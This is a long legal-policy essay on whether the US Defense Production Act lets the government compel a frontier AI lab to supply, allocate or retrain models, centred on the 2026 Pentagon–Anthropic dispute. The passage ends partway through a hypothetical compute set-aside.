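# Could the Defense Production Act let the US government control a frontier AI lab?

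## The Defense Production Act and the 2026 threat to use it on Anthropic

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a United States law that lets the president direct and finance private industry for national defense. Congress passed it in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, and has renewed it more than fifty times. The government used it to ration copper and aluminum in the 1950s and to speed up vaccine contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic.

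In February 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the frontier AI lab that makes the Claude models, because the company would not let the military use Claude for two purposes. Frontier labs are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The Act was built around metals and machinery, and how much control it gives the government over such a company depends first on which parts of the 1950 text are still in force.

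### Three titles out of seven

*The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) originally had seven titles. Title II let the government requisition private property, meaning take it by compulsion for its own use. Title IV covered prices and wages, Title V labor disputes, and Title VI consumer and real estate credit. Congress let all four lapse by the middle of 1953 and repealed them in 2009. Neenan and Nicastro (2023) rank the 1953 lapse as the most consequential change to the Act since its passage, in a Congressional Research Service report also titled *The Defense Production Act of 1950*.

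Only Titles I, III and VII of the Defense Production Act remain. Title I lets the government compel companies through priority orders and allocation. Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and various other provisions, including a power to demand information from companies. The Act no longer includes a requisition power that would let a president take a lab's property outright, so the government's power over a lab depends largely on how broadly Title I can be interpreted.

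Those words are in section 101(a), one long sentence that grants two powers. Under the priority power, the president may require that work on contracts he considers necessary for national defense "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order". To secure that priority, he may also "require acceptance and performance of such contracts or orders" by anyone "he finds to be capable of their performance". The allocation power, which is shorter and looser, lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense.

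The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the president can order a company to do a job but cannot use that power to order an engineer to work there. Section 104 bars wage and price controls unless Congress authorizes them by joint resolution. It also bars the government from using Title I to force private companies to do chemical or biological weapons work unless the president, or a cabinet-level official he designates, personally authorizes it. Congress evidently thought some military work needed higher-level approval, but in Title I it required that approval only for chemical and biological weapons, not for autonomous weapons or surveillance.

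Section 101(b) adds a scarcity test for using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes those findings as a condition on Title I in general, but the statute requires them only for controlling general distribution. An order for one company to serve one military customer does not obviously do that, so a lab that based its case on section 101(b) would have a weak argument.

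The powers in Title I all depend on the phrase "national defense", which section 702 defines broadly. The definition covers programs for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Congress has widened it over the decades, so a Korean War statute now applies to hurricanes and pandemics. A lab is unlikely to win a dispute with the Pentagon over the definition, because software that the armed forces use in operations easily fits it and the president decides what is "necessary or appropriate".

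### Who holds the powers

The Act gives its powers to the president, who delegates them to other officials. Executive Order 13603, which Barack Obama signed in 2012, divides the Title I powers among six cabinet secretaries by type of resource. Agriculture has food, Energy has energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transportation, and Defense has only water. The secretary of commerce has all other materials, services and facilities, so AI models and data centers fall under that secretary's authority.

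The Pentagon still has a lot of practical power under the DPA. The secretary of defense determines in writing which military programs qualify for DPA support. The Commerce Department runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), the rules that put Title I into practice, and through it allows the Defense Department to place rated orders, which carry DPA priority. Hegseth's department could therefore have put a priority rating on an Anthropic contract by itself, but it would have needed Commerce or a new delegation from the president to allocate Anthropic's services.

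The president can change such delegations simply by issuing another executive order. Donald Trump revised the 2012 scheme twice in 2026. The second revision, in September, let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy-related powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), a local news report.

### What happens to a company that refuses

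Section 103 of the Act, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4513, makes it a crime to willfully disobey Title I or an order under it. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but the prison term is more serious because individuals would serve it.

Section 706 of the Act also lets the government ask a court for an injunction, a judge's order to comply. Agencies repeat this in their own rules, such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency's, where eCFR's *Violations, penalties, and remedies* lists an injunction alongside the criminal penalties. For a large company, an injunction is probably a more serious threat than those penalties, because a judge can punish defiance as contempt, with fines that grow until the company complies.

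Under section 707, a company is not liable for damages or penalties that result from complying with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. For example, if a rated order forces a lab to deliver computing capacity to a bank a month late, the bank cannot collect damages from the lab. Section 707 does not, however, make the government cover a company's losses. In *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under DPA orders asked the government to reimburse what they had paid to settle veterans' lawsuits. The Supreme Court refused, holding that section 707 gave them only a defense against claims.

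Together, these rules make open defiance look unwise, even for a company that believes the order is unlawful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), expects a lab to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which would suspend the DPA order while the case proceeds. Rozenshtein (2026) reports Bullock's view in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* and notes that courts can sometimes grant a restraining order within days. This approach lets the company avoid prosecution and keep the section 707 shield while it challenges the order in court.

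This works best where compliance is reversible. A lab can restore a contract term it dropped for a week, but it cannot undo the disclosure of its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Its lawyers would therefore want the restraining order before the lab hands over the weights.

### Does the Act cover AI at all?

Before Hegseth, President Joe Biden had applied the DPA to AI companies through Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. The order required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training runs, model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any model then on the market had used. By January 2024 the White House was preparing to collect the first reports, according to *AI companies to start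 safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024).

Biden relied on Title VII, where Section 705 lets the president demand information "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act, expressly including information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Violating the section carries the same maximum penalty as violating Title I. The section also restricts the government from publishing information that companies submit in confidence, according to the text on govinfo, the federal publishing site.

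The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, argued that Biden's rule went beyond the Act. LawAI replied in 2024 that critics' public objections were weak. The disagreement is about what the information is for. A survey of which companies can train very large models, and how well they guard them, closely resembles a typical study of industrial capacity. An ongoing requirement to report safety-test results looks more like product regulation, which was not Congress's purpose in passing the DPA. But section 705 is broad and leaves the judgment of what is necessary largely to the president, and a model's reliability affects whether the military could depend on it. LawAI seems to have the stronger argument based on the text. No court settled the matter, because Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

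This history was awkward for Anthropic. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a company to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. Title I also weakens that argument, because it covers "services" as well as materials, and the government already regularly places priority orders for software and IT services. It would be strange for the Act to cover all other software but not a language model that customers use over the internet.

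A duty to file reports, however, leaves a company free to run its business as it likes, while a Title I order lets the government dictate whom the company serves and possibly on what terms. Rozenshtein calls going from reporting requirements to such orders an enormous escalation, and adds that Republicans had attacked even Biden's reporting rule as overreach.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over usage restrictions, the contract terms that forbid a customer to use a model for certain purposes. The restrictions in dispute barred the use of Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic had kept both restrictions since it entered the defense market, and the Pentagon had originally signed a contract that included them.

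Hegseth changed Pentagon policy in January 2026 with an AI strategy memorandum directing that all of the department's AI contracts adopt standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days. The Pentagon reasoned that Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, that the department is responsible for staying within those limits, and that a supplier should not add its own. This argument has some merit, because a military that plans around a tool has good reason to worry that the vendor could veto some uses of it. Anthropic's difficulty was that "lawful" is a weak safeguard where little law exists, and Congress had passed no substantive rules for military AI. Rozenshtein thinks that gap was the real cause of the dispute, and that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

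On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. He warned that if it refused, he would invoke the DPA to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. Other leading labs had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also agreed to them for classified work, which left Anthropic as the only leading lab still refusing.

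The threat was vague. Rozenshtein inferred from the available reporting that Hegseth had Title I in mind, but it was unclear whether Hegseth wanted Claude under a new contract or a Claude retrained to drop its built-in limits, which raise quite different questions about what the priority power can make a company supply. The vagueness may have helped the government. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces who has studied the Act, observes that merely having a possible legal power can give the government enough leverage to get its way without using it.

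The DPA threat had not secured an agreement with Anthropic by Friday, February 27, but Hegseth did not issue a DPA order. He instead moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a procurement label meant for vendors whose products could endanger military systems.

The two measures rest on conflicting premises. For a DPA order, the premise is that the military needs a product so badly that the government must force the company to supply it, while for a supply-chain-risk designation it is that the product is too dangerous to buy. Hegseth had raised both as options, and Rozenshtein remarked two days before the deadline that they were hard to reconcile. The switch also meant that no judge ruled on whether Title I could override a lab's usage restrictions, so the government's strongest reading of the Act was still untested at the end of February.

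### Other powers, later in the year

The government later exerted control over frontier labs in 2026, but the measures that drew public attention did not go through the Defense Production Act. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By July the administration was dictating which companies could get access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) found that the administration had still not published the framework behind these decisions, and that it was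 unclear even which models the framework covered.

These measures restrict who may have a model, whereas the DPA's distinctive use is to make a company supply someone it would rather refuse. The June episode suggests that the government can get a great deal of control over a lab without that power, as long as it wants the lab to withhold something.

No DPA order to a frontier lab appears to have become public by early December 2026. One could still have been issued, because a rated order is a purchasing document between a buyer and a supplier, and the government does not have to announce it. The administration's visible uses of the Act that autumn were for other purposes. In October it turned to DPA funding to raise gasoline and diesel output, but experts in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas and diesel production* were skeptical of the plan.

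### An Act close to its expiry date

Most of the DPA is temporary and is now due to expire on December 11, 2026. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending bill, H.R. 6500, extended the previous deadline of September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

Government funding runs out on the same day. At the end of November, Congress had yet to pass another stopgap, and the White House reportedly wanted one that ran to March 31, while some Democrats preferred February, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). On December 3, Senate leaders were preparing a package that would combine a stopgap with the annual defense policy bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).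 Either part of the package could include a DPA extension, as September's stopgap and the fiscal year 2019 defense policy bill did.

A lapse would probably be short. Neenan and Nicastro recount that the Act expired in October 1990 and that Congress renewed it in August 1991, backdating the renewal to cover the gap. A company that received a Title I order during a lapse would still be in a much stronger position than usual, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish a refusal that was not a crime at the time, even if Congress later backdates the Act.

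Congress is also considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), which would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, and rework its financing powers. It would also change Title I by letting the president use the priority power only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster he has declared under the Stafford Act (the main federal disaster-relief law), or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, two months after the Anthropic ultimatum. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

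Under the current text, Hegseth needed no emergency to threaten Anthropic, only a judgment that the order would promote national defense. H.R. 7688 would require the government to name an emergency and explain how the order addresses it. That might constrain the government only slightly, since presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority and do so often. But a disagreement over contract language is hard to describe as an emergency, and a lab asking for a restraining order would have a specific justification to challenge.

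## Priority orders: making a lab sell or build a system

A rated order is a government purchase order that includes a priority rating, a specific delivery date, the signature of someone authorized to place such orders, and a statement that the supplier must follow the DPAS rules. Under those rules, which are in the Code of Federal Regulations, "immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as delivery dates.

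### How a rated order works

*A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) says the Commerce Department has authorized four agencies to place rated orders: the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. A DX order takes precedence over a DO order, and both take precedence over unrated ones. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve a DX rating for the Pentagon. Commerce can also issue a directive that overrides even a DX order.

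The supplier has fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and ten for a DX order. It may not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. It has to delay other customers' orders only if it cannot otherwise meet the rated order's delivery date.

A company that needs parts or services to fill a rated order must also put the same rating on its own orders for them, and its suppliers must do the same with theirs. A lab that rents servers would therefore pass the rating to its cloud provider. But without specific authority, the rating does not cover production equipment or plant expansion, so a lab probably could not use one rated order to get priority for chips to fill a new data center.

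Priority orders are routine for defense contractors. According to Baker, the Defense Department uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year. *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025) cites a Government Accountability Office count of over 2.5 million rated contracts and orders across all agencies from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, or roughly 360,000 a year.

Ramish and his co-authors, writing during the lapse in the Act that began on September 30, 2025, explain that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, but that existing ones continue and the section 707 liability shield never expires. A lab that had already accepted a rated order would still be bound by it if the Act lapsed again on December 11.

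Suppose a lab can run 1,000 units of work at once and has sold all of that capacity. Commercial customers have 700 units under unrated contracts, and the Energy Department has 300 under a DO order. On June 1 the Pentagon places a DX order for 400 units, starting July 1.

Although the lab is full, it cannot refuse the order just because it conflicts with unrated or lower-rated ones. It takes the 400 units from its commercial customers, leaving them with 300, and the Energy Department keeps everything it had. If the Pentagon had ordered 800 units, the lab would have taken all 700 commercial units and 100 of the Energy Department's. If instead a second DX order, for 700 units, followed the original order for 400 and had the same delivery date, the lab could not fill both, so it would have to reject that date for the second order and offer the earliest one it could meet.

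The priority power is enough if the government only wants faster access to a model that a lab already sells. Rozenshtein calls this use well established and notes that Anthropic and the Pentagon were not fighting about it.

### When a company may refuse

The DPAS rules let a supplier reject a rated order on several optional grounds, as long as it does not discriminate among customers. The two that matter most for a lab are that the buyer will not meet the lab's "regularly established terms of sale or payment" and that the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

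A company may also reject a rated order for an item that it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. A lab could use this ground to refuse an order for an internal model that it has never sold. If a company has sold some of the item, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it sold in those two years. That limit makes sense for machine parts, but it is hard to apply to a model that can serve any number of customers if there are enough chips.

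The phrase that introduces these grounds, "Unless otherwise directed by Commerce", weakens them all. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that a company can push back, but the government may try to overrule it.

The Pentagon alone cannot set aside a lab's grounds for refusing an order, so a refusal at least forces the commerce secretary to get involved. But Commerce cannot exceed the power Congress granted in section 101. If it ordered a lab to supply something the lab does not sell, the dispute would be over whether section 101 authorizes the order.

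### Existing contracts, new contracts or new products?

Baker thinks the statute can be read more than one way. Section 101 gives priority to "performance under contracts or orders", and the word "under" suggests that a contract already exists. But the president may also "require acceptance and performance of such contracts or orders", which could cover any new order or only orders under existing contracts. Even if the phrase covers new orders, it is unclear whether a company must accept one for a product it does not ordinarily make.

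The narrowest reading, that the power covers only existing contracts, is hard to defend. A company has already accepted any contract it has signed, so the word "acceptance" would add very little. The DPAS rules also require companies to accept every rated order unless an exception applies.

Whether the government can order a new product is a closer question. Its best textual argument is that section 101 covers anyone the president "finds to be capable" of performing the contract, and a company can be capable of making something it doesn't already sell. The best reply is that the president may require a company to accept a contract only "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and when a product doesn't exist yet, there are no other orders for the contract to take priority over.

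Baker reported in 2021 that the websites of Homeland Security and its Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) seemed to take the broad view, under which companies must accept contracts even for products they do not ordinarily make. Rozenshtein repeats this. But in its quick guide for contractors, FEMA tells a business to accept a rated order if the material or service "is normally sold by that business". FEMA's priorities rule, which the legal site Counsel Stack reprints, also lets companies refuse an order for an item they do not supply. The guide and the rule are poor support for a claim that a lab must build something new, whatever the websites implied in 2021.

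The ventilators that General Motors and Ford made in 2020 are an uncertain precedent for the broad view. They show that a company can switch products in an emergency, but they leave open whether the government can force an unwilling one to do so. Baker points out that the carmakers, which do not normally make medical devices, partnered with companies that do. He describes the government as settling such questions case by case during the pandemic.

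### Agent Orange

The herbicide Agent Orange is a better test because one supplier was unwilling. Schall (1994), in *Hercules Incorporated v. the United States*, recounts that the Wm. T. Thompson Company declined to bid on the work. The government then used the DPA to make it supply the herbicide under contracts dated 1967 and 1968. The company delivered 333,685 gallons, made to a government formula on which it had no input, according to Counsel Stack's *Wm. T. Thompson Co. v. United States*.

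This is strong evidence that the government has read the Act to cover new contracts with unwilling companies. It is weaker evidence that this reading extends to new products, because Agent Orange was an equal blend of two herbicides and Thompson already made products containing both. The later lawsuits were about who should pay for the consequences, so the courts did not have to decide whether Thompson could have refused.

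Vietnam veterans sued the manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on dioxin, a toxic contaminant, and the companies settled for $180 million in 1984. Thompson's share was about $3.1 million, and Hercules, another manufacturer, owed about $18.8 million. Both sought reimbursement from the government, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected their claim by six votes to two in *Hercules, Inc. et al. v. United States* (1996), even though the government had compelled Thompson's production, set detailed specifications and known more about the hazards than the companies had.

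A lab that built a military model under protest could face the same problem if the model contributed to deaths. Baker thinks section 707 does not cover tort claims, meaning lawsuits over injuries and other civil wrongs. In its *Hercules* brief, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the section protects a company only against claims by customers whose orders it had to displace or delay.

The lab might still have the government contractor defense. The trial court in the Agent Orange cases required a company to show that the government set the specifications, that the product met them, and that the government knew at least as much as the company about the dangers. The last condition would be hard for a frontier lab to meet, because it normally knows far more than its customers about how its models fail. It would want to warn the government in writing before it delivered anything.

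### The same model without usage restrictions

The government might order a model that the lab already sells but refuse the lab's usage restrictions. Rozenshtein thinks this was most likely the demand at issue in February, and that the result depends on whether the model without those restrictions counts as the same product.

The government would argue that a model sold without usage restrictions is obviously the same product, because its weights and capabilities are identical and only the contract has changed. By the same reasoning, a truck is the same product whether or not its sales contract prohibits off-road driving.

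Anthropic would say that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. That argument is more plausible for a hosted model than for a truck, because a truck maker's work ends at delivery, while a lab that hosts a model runs it every time the customer uses it. The lab could argue that running a mass surveillance system is a service it does not perform.

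Anthropic's earlier dealings with the government help both sides. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, note that the company had already built Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions for national security work. Its government terms also allowed some uses that it forbade to civilians, such as analyzing lawfully collected foreign intelligence. This helps the government because it shows that Anthropic's terms were negotiable. But Anthropic kept its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons even in Claude Gov, which supports its own case.

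In ordinary English, the government has the better argument that the product is the same with or without the restrictions. But the lab can still reject the order until Commerce directs otherwise. If the restrictions are part of the product, the lab does not supply what the government wants. If they are contract terms, the government is refusing to meet the lab's regular terms of sale, though a court might read "terms of sale" narrowly, to mean things like price and credit, and rule out this second ground.

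Section 101(a)(1) does not address whether a power to require "acceptance" of a contract includes a power to write its terms. The government would probably also rely on the allocation power, which expressly mentions "conditions". Bullock thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government.

Joel Dodge, an attorney at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, is much more skeptical. He told AP that the government has never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service, and that he would not expect it to win in court. The lack of precedent helps Anthropic, but perhaps less than Dodge suggests. Few suppliers have tried to tell the military what it may do with their products, so the government has had little reason to try using the Act this way.

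A lab can also change which legal question it faces by building its limits into the system instead of the contract, because the government would then have to demand a different system to remove them. Lee and colleagues report that OpenAI did something like this. On the day the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, OpenAI announced a deal that it said preserved very similar limits through technical design instead of contractual prohibitions.

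### Forced retraining

An order to retrain a model is much harder to defend. Rozenshtein gives the government's best argument, which is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. On this view, retraining Claude is a service, and the president can require a capable company to perform it.

Under the definition, development work can be a service, but the government would also need to show that a company must perform a service it does not offer. The exception for "a service not performed" would be pointless if the government could compel any work that counts as a service.

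Claude Gov gives the government a better argument. Anthropic had already adapted a model for national security customers, so the government could say that adapting models is a service the company performs and that the order is only for a different version. The DPAS rules treat a "minor variation in size or design" as part of an existing rated order if the change comes before production starts.

Removing a limit that the company considers essential does not seem like a minor change. Lee and colleagues argue that safety training shapes how a model reasons, so removing it produces "a fundamentally different system" with unpredictable behavior. That is probably too sweeping, since Claude Gov shows that a lab can loosen some limits in a controlled way. But agreeing to make one variation does not commit a company to making all of them, and a model retrained to do something its maker has always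 refused to sell looks like a new product. Rozenshtein also finds this the easier case for the company.

The government also could not use the priority power to stop Anthropic's engineers from quitting, because the power excludes employment contracts.

Courts applying the major questions doctrine want clear words from Congress before they accept a claim of vast executive power. Rozenshtein cites the U.S. Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, as a recent example, but it is weaker support than he implies. Six justices held that an emergency powers law did not authorize President Trump's tariffs, and only three of them, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

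The three justices who used the doctrine did make two points that would help a lab. They saw no exception for emergency statutes, and they held against the government the fact that no president had used the law for tariffs in half a century. Dodge says much the same about using the DPA to force a redesign.

The government would answer that the DPA, unlike the tariff law, is expressly about compelling companies to act, and that retraining one model is tiny compared with taxing imports from nearly every country. The lab would reply that the claimed power is broad, because it would let the president make companies redesign any product he thinks the military needs.

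That reply may not win enough votes. Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, objected to extending the doctrine into foreign affairs, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open*, and they might well object to applying it to military supply. A lab would be wise to lead with the text of section 101, which could appeal to justices who reject the doctrine.

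In 2015 the government asked a federal court in New York to make Apple bypass the passcode on an iPhone. It relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. The magistrate judge refused in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc.* (Orenstein, 2016). ZwillGen's *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016) explains that he objected to forcing a private company with no alleged part in the crime to work for the government.

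In an earlier order in the case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (2015) framed the issue as whether the government wanted the court to fill a gap that Congress had overlooked or wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer".

This analogy gives a lab only limited help. The All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws, whereas Congress wrote the DPA specifically to make private companies work for the government. The Apple ruling also came from a magistrate judge, so other courts need not follow it. It does show a judge reluctant to make a company work against its own product, which might influence another judge who already finds section 101 ambiguous.

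A lab could argue that the First Amendment protects its training decisions as editorial choices, and that forcing it to remove a model's limits would compel it to express values it rejects. Rozenshtein points to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression. Several justices doubted how far that principle extends, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers AI training.

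The government would reply that it wants a working tool and does not care what Anthropic expresses. A model that picks targets for a drone is not speaking to anyone in the usual sense, and nobody would mistake the output of a classified military system for the company's opinions. This argument seems persuasive for a narrow order covering one military application.

The compelled-speech objection is stronger if the order reaches the model's general behavior. Anthropic trains Claude against a written set of principles, and an order to rewrite them would look much more like compelled speech than an order for better targeting software. Anthropic's lawsuit, filed on March 9, 2026, alleges that the government retaliated against the company for its speech. A court could rule for Anthropic on that claim without deciding whether training a model is speech.

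## Allocation orders: directing compute, services and model weights

An allocation order lets the government decide how a company divides up what it has, whether or not any agency is ready to buy. This makes it closer to rationing than a rated order, which is a purchase.

*Allocation Actions*, the Commerce Department's rules in the eCFR, provides for three types of allocation order. A set-aside makes a company reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that may come later. A directive makes it do or stop doing something, such as cutting production of an item or diverting capacity to another purpose. An allotment caps how much of a resource may go to a specific use. Allotments were central to the Korean War economy. Under the Controlled Materials Plan of 1951, manufacturers could order steel, copper and aluminum only up to the amounts the government had allotted them.

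A company has fewer grounds for refusing an allocation order than a rated order. The rules for allocation orders contain no exception for things the company doesn't supply or for buyers who reject its usual terms. If it cannot comply in full, it must tell Commerce immediately and comply as far as it can in the meantime.

Commerce may allocate only if rated orders cannot secure enough supply for national defense, or if relying on them would severely disrupt the civilian economy for a long time. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers. Before allocating, it must write a plan that lists the resources and companies involved, the share of capacity it will take, the dates, and the likely effect on civilian customers.

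### Does the Act cover chips, cloud services and weights?

The president can allocate only "materials, services, and facilities". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section for the Act defines those terms. Congress wrote most of the current definitions in 1992, long before companies sold access to language models.

"Facilities" includes buildings and other improvements to land (except farms, places of worship and private homes), and services relating to the use of those buildings and improvements. "Materials" includes raw materials, components, products and "items of supply", and technical information or services ancillary to their use. "Services" includes any effort needed for, or incidental to, developing, producing, delivering or using an industrial resource or critical technology item. It also includes efforts that support other national defense programs.

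Compute fits these definitions easily. A data center is a facility, the chips inside it are products, and renting them out is a service relating to the use of the building. Access to a hosted model is very probably a service too, because running Claude for the Pentagon is an effort that supports a defense program.

Model weights are harder to classify because none of the three definitions mentions software or data. The government could call weights a product, which is plausible for a company that licenses or publishes them but less so for one that sells only access. It could also call them technical information, but that category covers information ancillary to some other material, such as a machine's manual. The government's strongest argument is that all three definitions use the word "includes", so a court could treat the lists as incomplete.

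### When the government must find scarcity

The Congressional Research Service treats the scarcity findings in section 101(b) as required for any use of Title I, but the text Baker quotes requires them only for controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market.

The full text of the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* section shows that Baker's version is right. The neighboring section 101(c), on domestic energy supplies, requires findings even for an order that only gives one contract priority, so Congress could have written the broader condition here too. The history also supports Baker's version. In 1953 Congress kept the Title I powers for defense production but generally ended their use in the civilian market unless the President made the required findings. And the Pentagon's routine use of rated orders would make little sense if each one needed a presidential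 finding of scarcity.

In March 2020, President Trump made the findings that section 101(b) requires for controlling distribution in the civilian market. They covered protective equipment and ventilators, and the same executive order let the health secretary control how those supplies were distributed in that market.

Under the Congressional Research Service's reading of section 101(b), the president would have to find that Claude is scarce before he could direct Anthropic to do anything under Title I. That finding would be awkward to make about software that a lab can copy at will. But the section's actual text gives Anthropic no such protection, and it may not cover services at all because it refers only to a "material". Section 101(b) would matter much more if the government tried to decide which companies across the country could have advanced chips, though chips are scarce enough that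 a president could probably make the required findings.

A lab would do better to rely on Commerce's own rule that every allocation order must be a last resort. Courts generally hold agencies to their own rules until the agencies change them. The February dispute was about contract terms, and nobody claimed that the Pentagon could not get enough Claude.

The president may be able to bypass those rules. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) notes in a footnote that the similar limits on rated orders come from regulations and do not restrict what the president can require by executive order. The same reasoning would apply to allocation orders.

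### Seventy years of near disuse

Baker wrote in 2021 that the executive branch appeared not to have used the allocation power since the Korean War, except to designate airliners that the military could call on in an emergency. But Rozenshtein writes that the Trump and Biden administrations used the power during the pandemic to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits.

Most of this conflict is about labels. Rozenshtein discusses allocation together with the power to make companies accept contracts, and the government got most of what it wanted in the pandemic by giving certain contracts priority, which Baker calls "soft" allocation. But the government invoked the allocation power itself at least once, in April 2020, when a temporary Federal Emergency Management Agency rule stopped companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without the agency's approval.

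The more important gap for a lab is that Congress did not add "services" to the allocation clause until 1991. The Korean War orders rationed metals under the earlier clause, which covered only materials and facilities, so they are weak precedents for allocating access to a hosted model.

Baker also notes that there has been little litigation and that most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. He expects a challenger to argue that the power has lapsed through disuse. That argument should fail, because the Supreme Court held in *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953) that a law survives the executive's failure to enforce it, and Congress broadened this clause in 1991. A lab could make better use of the long disuse in a major questions argument, as evidence that nobody understood the power to be so broad.

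With so few precedents, a judge would start with the statute's text, and Baker points out that many judges stop there if the text is plain. The text is very broad, which favors the government. But since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A court would probably let the president decide whether an allocation is necessary, but decide for itself what counts as an allocation.

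### Can "conditions" remove usage restrictions?

The president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. Read literally, this would let him allocate part of Anthropic's service to the Pentagon on the condition that Anthropic not enforce its usage restrictions. The government would not have to prove that Claude without those restrictions is the same product, because the exception for things a company doesn't supply applies only to rated orders. Rozenshtein cautiously leans toward the government because the allocation power is so broad.

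Anthropic would reply that allocating something means dividing it among those who want it. The Pentagon already had Claude, and dropping a contract term would not change anyone's share. The company could add that "conditions" most naturally means conditions on the recipient. In 1951, for example, the government might have given a factory copper on the condition that it made shell casings.

The government has a good answer to the first point because it can allocate among uses as well as users. Commerce's definition of an allotment refers to a "specific use". If Anthropic refuses all surveillance work, none of its capacity goes to that use, and an order could direct some there. This doesn't fully answer the point about recipients, but it makes removing a restriction look much more like ordinary allocation.

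The current rules help the government less. They bar a company from responding to an allocation order with terms different from those it used before. Anthropic's restrictions predate the dispute, so keeping them would not violate that rule. Commerce could still issue a directive telling Anthropic to stop enforcing them, but the example directives in the eCFR all concern production and the use of resources, and none involves rewriting a contract.

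Rozenshtein leans toward the government, which seems right on the statute alone. The case is closer when the rules are also considered, because Commerce would have to explain how a dispute over terms amounts to a shortage. The argument also gives little support to forced retraining, since dividing up an existing service does not produce a different model.

### A set-aside of a fifth of a lab's compute

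Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips. It uses 40,000 to serve customers and is about to train a new model on the other 60,000. The training should take 100 days from March 1. Commerce then orders the lab to set aside 20,000 chips from March 1 to August 31.

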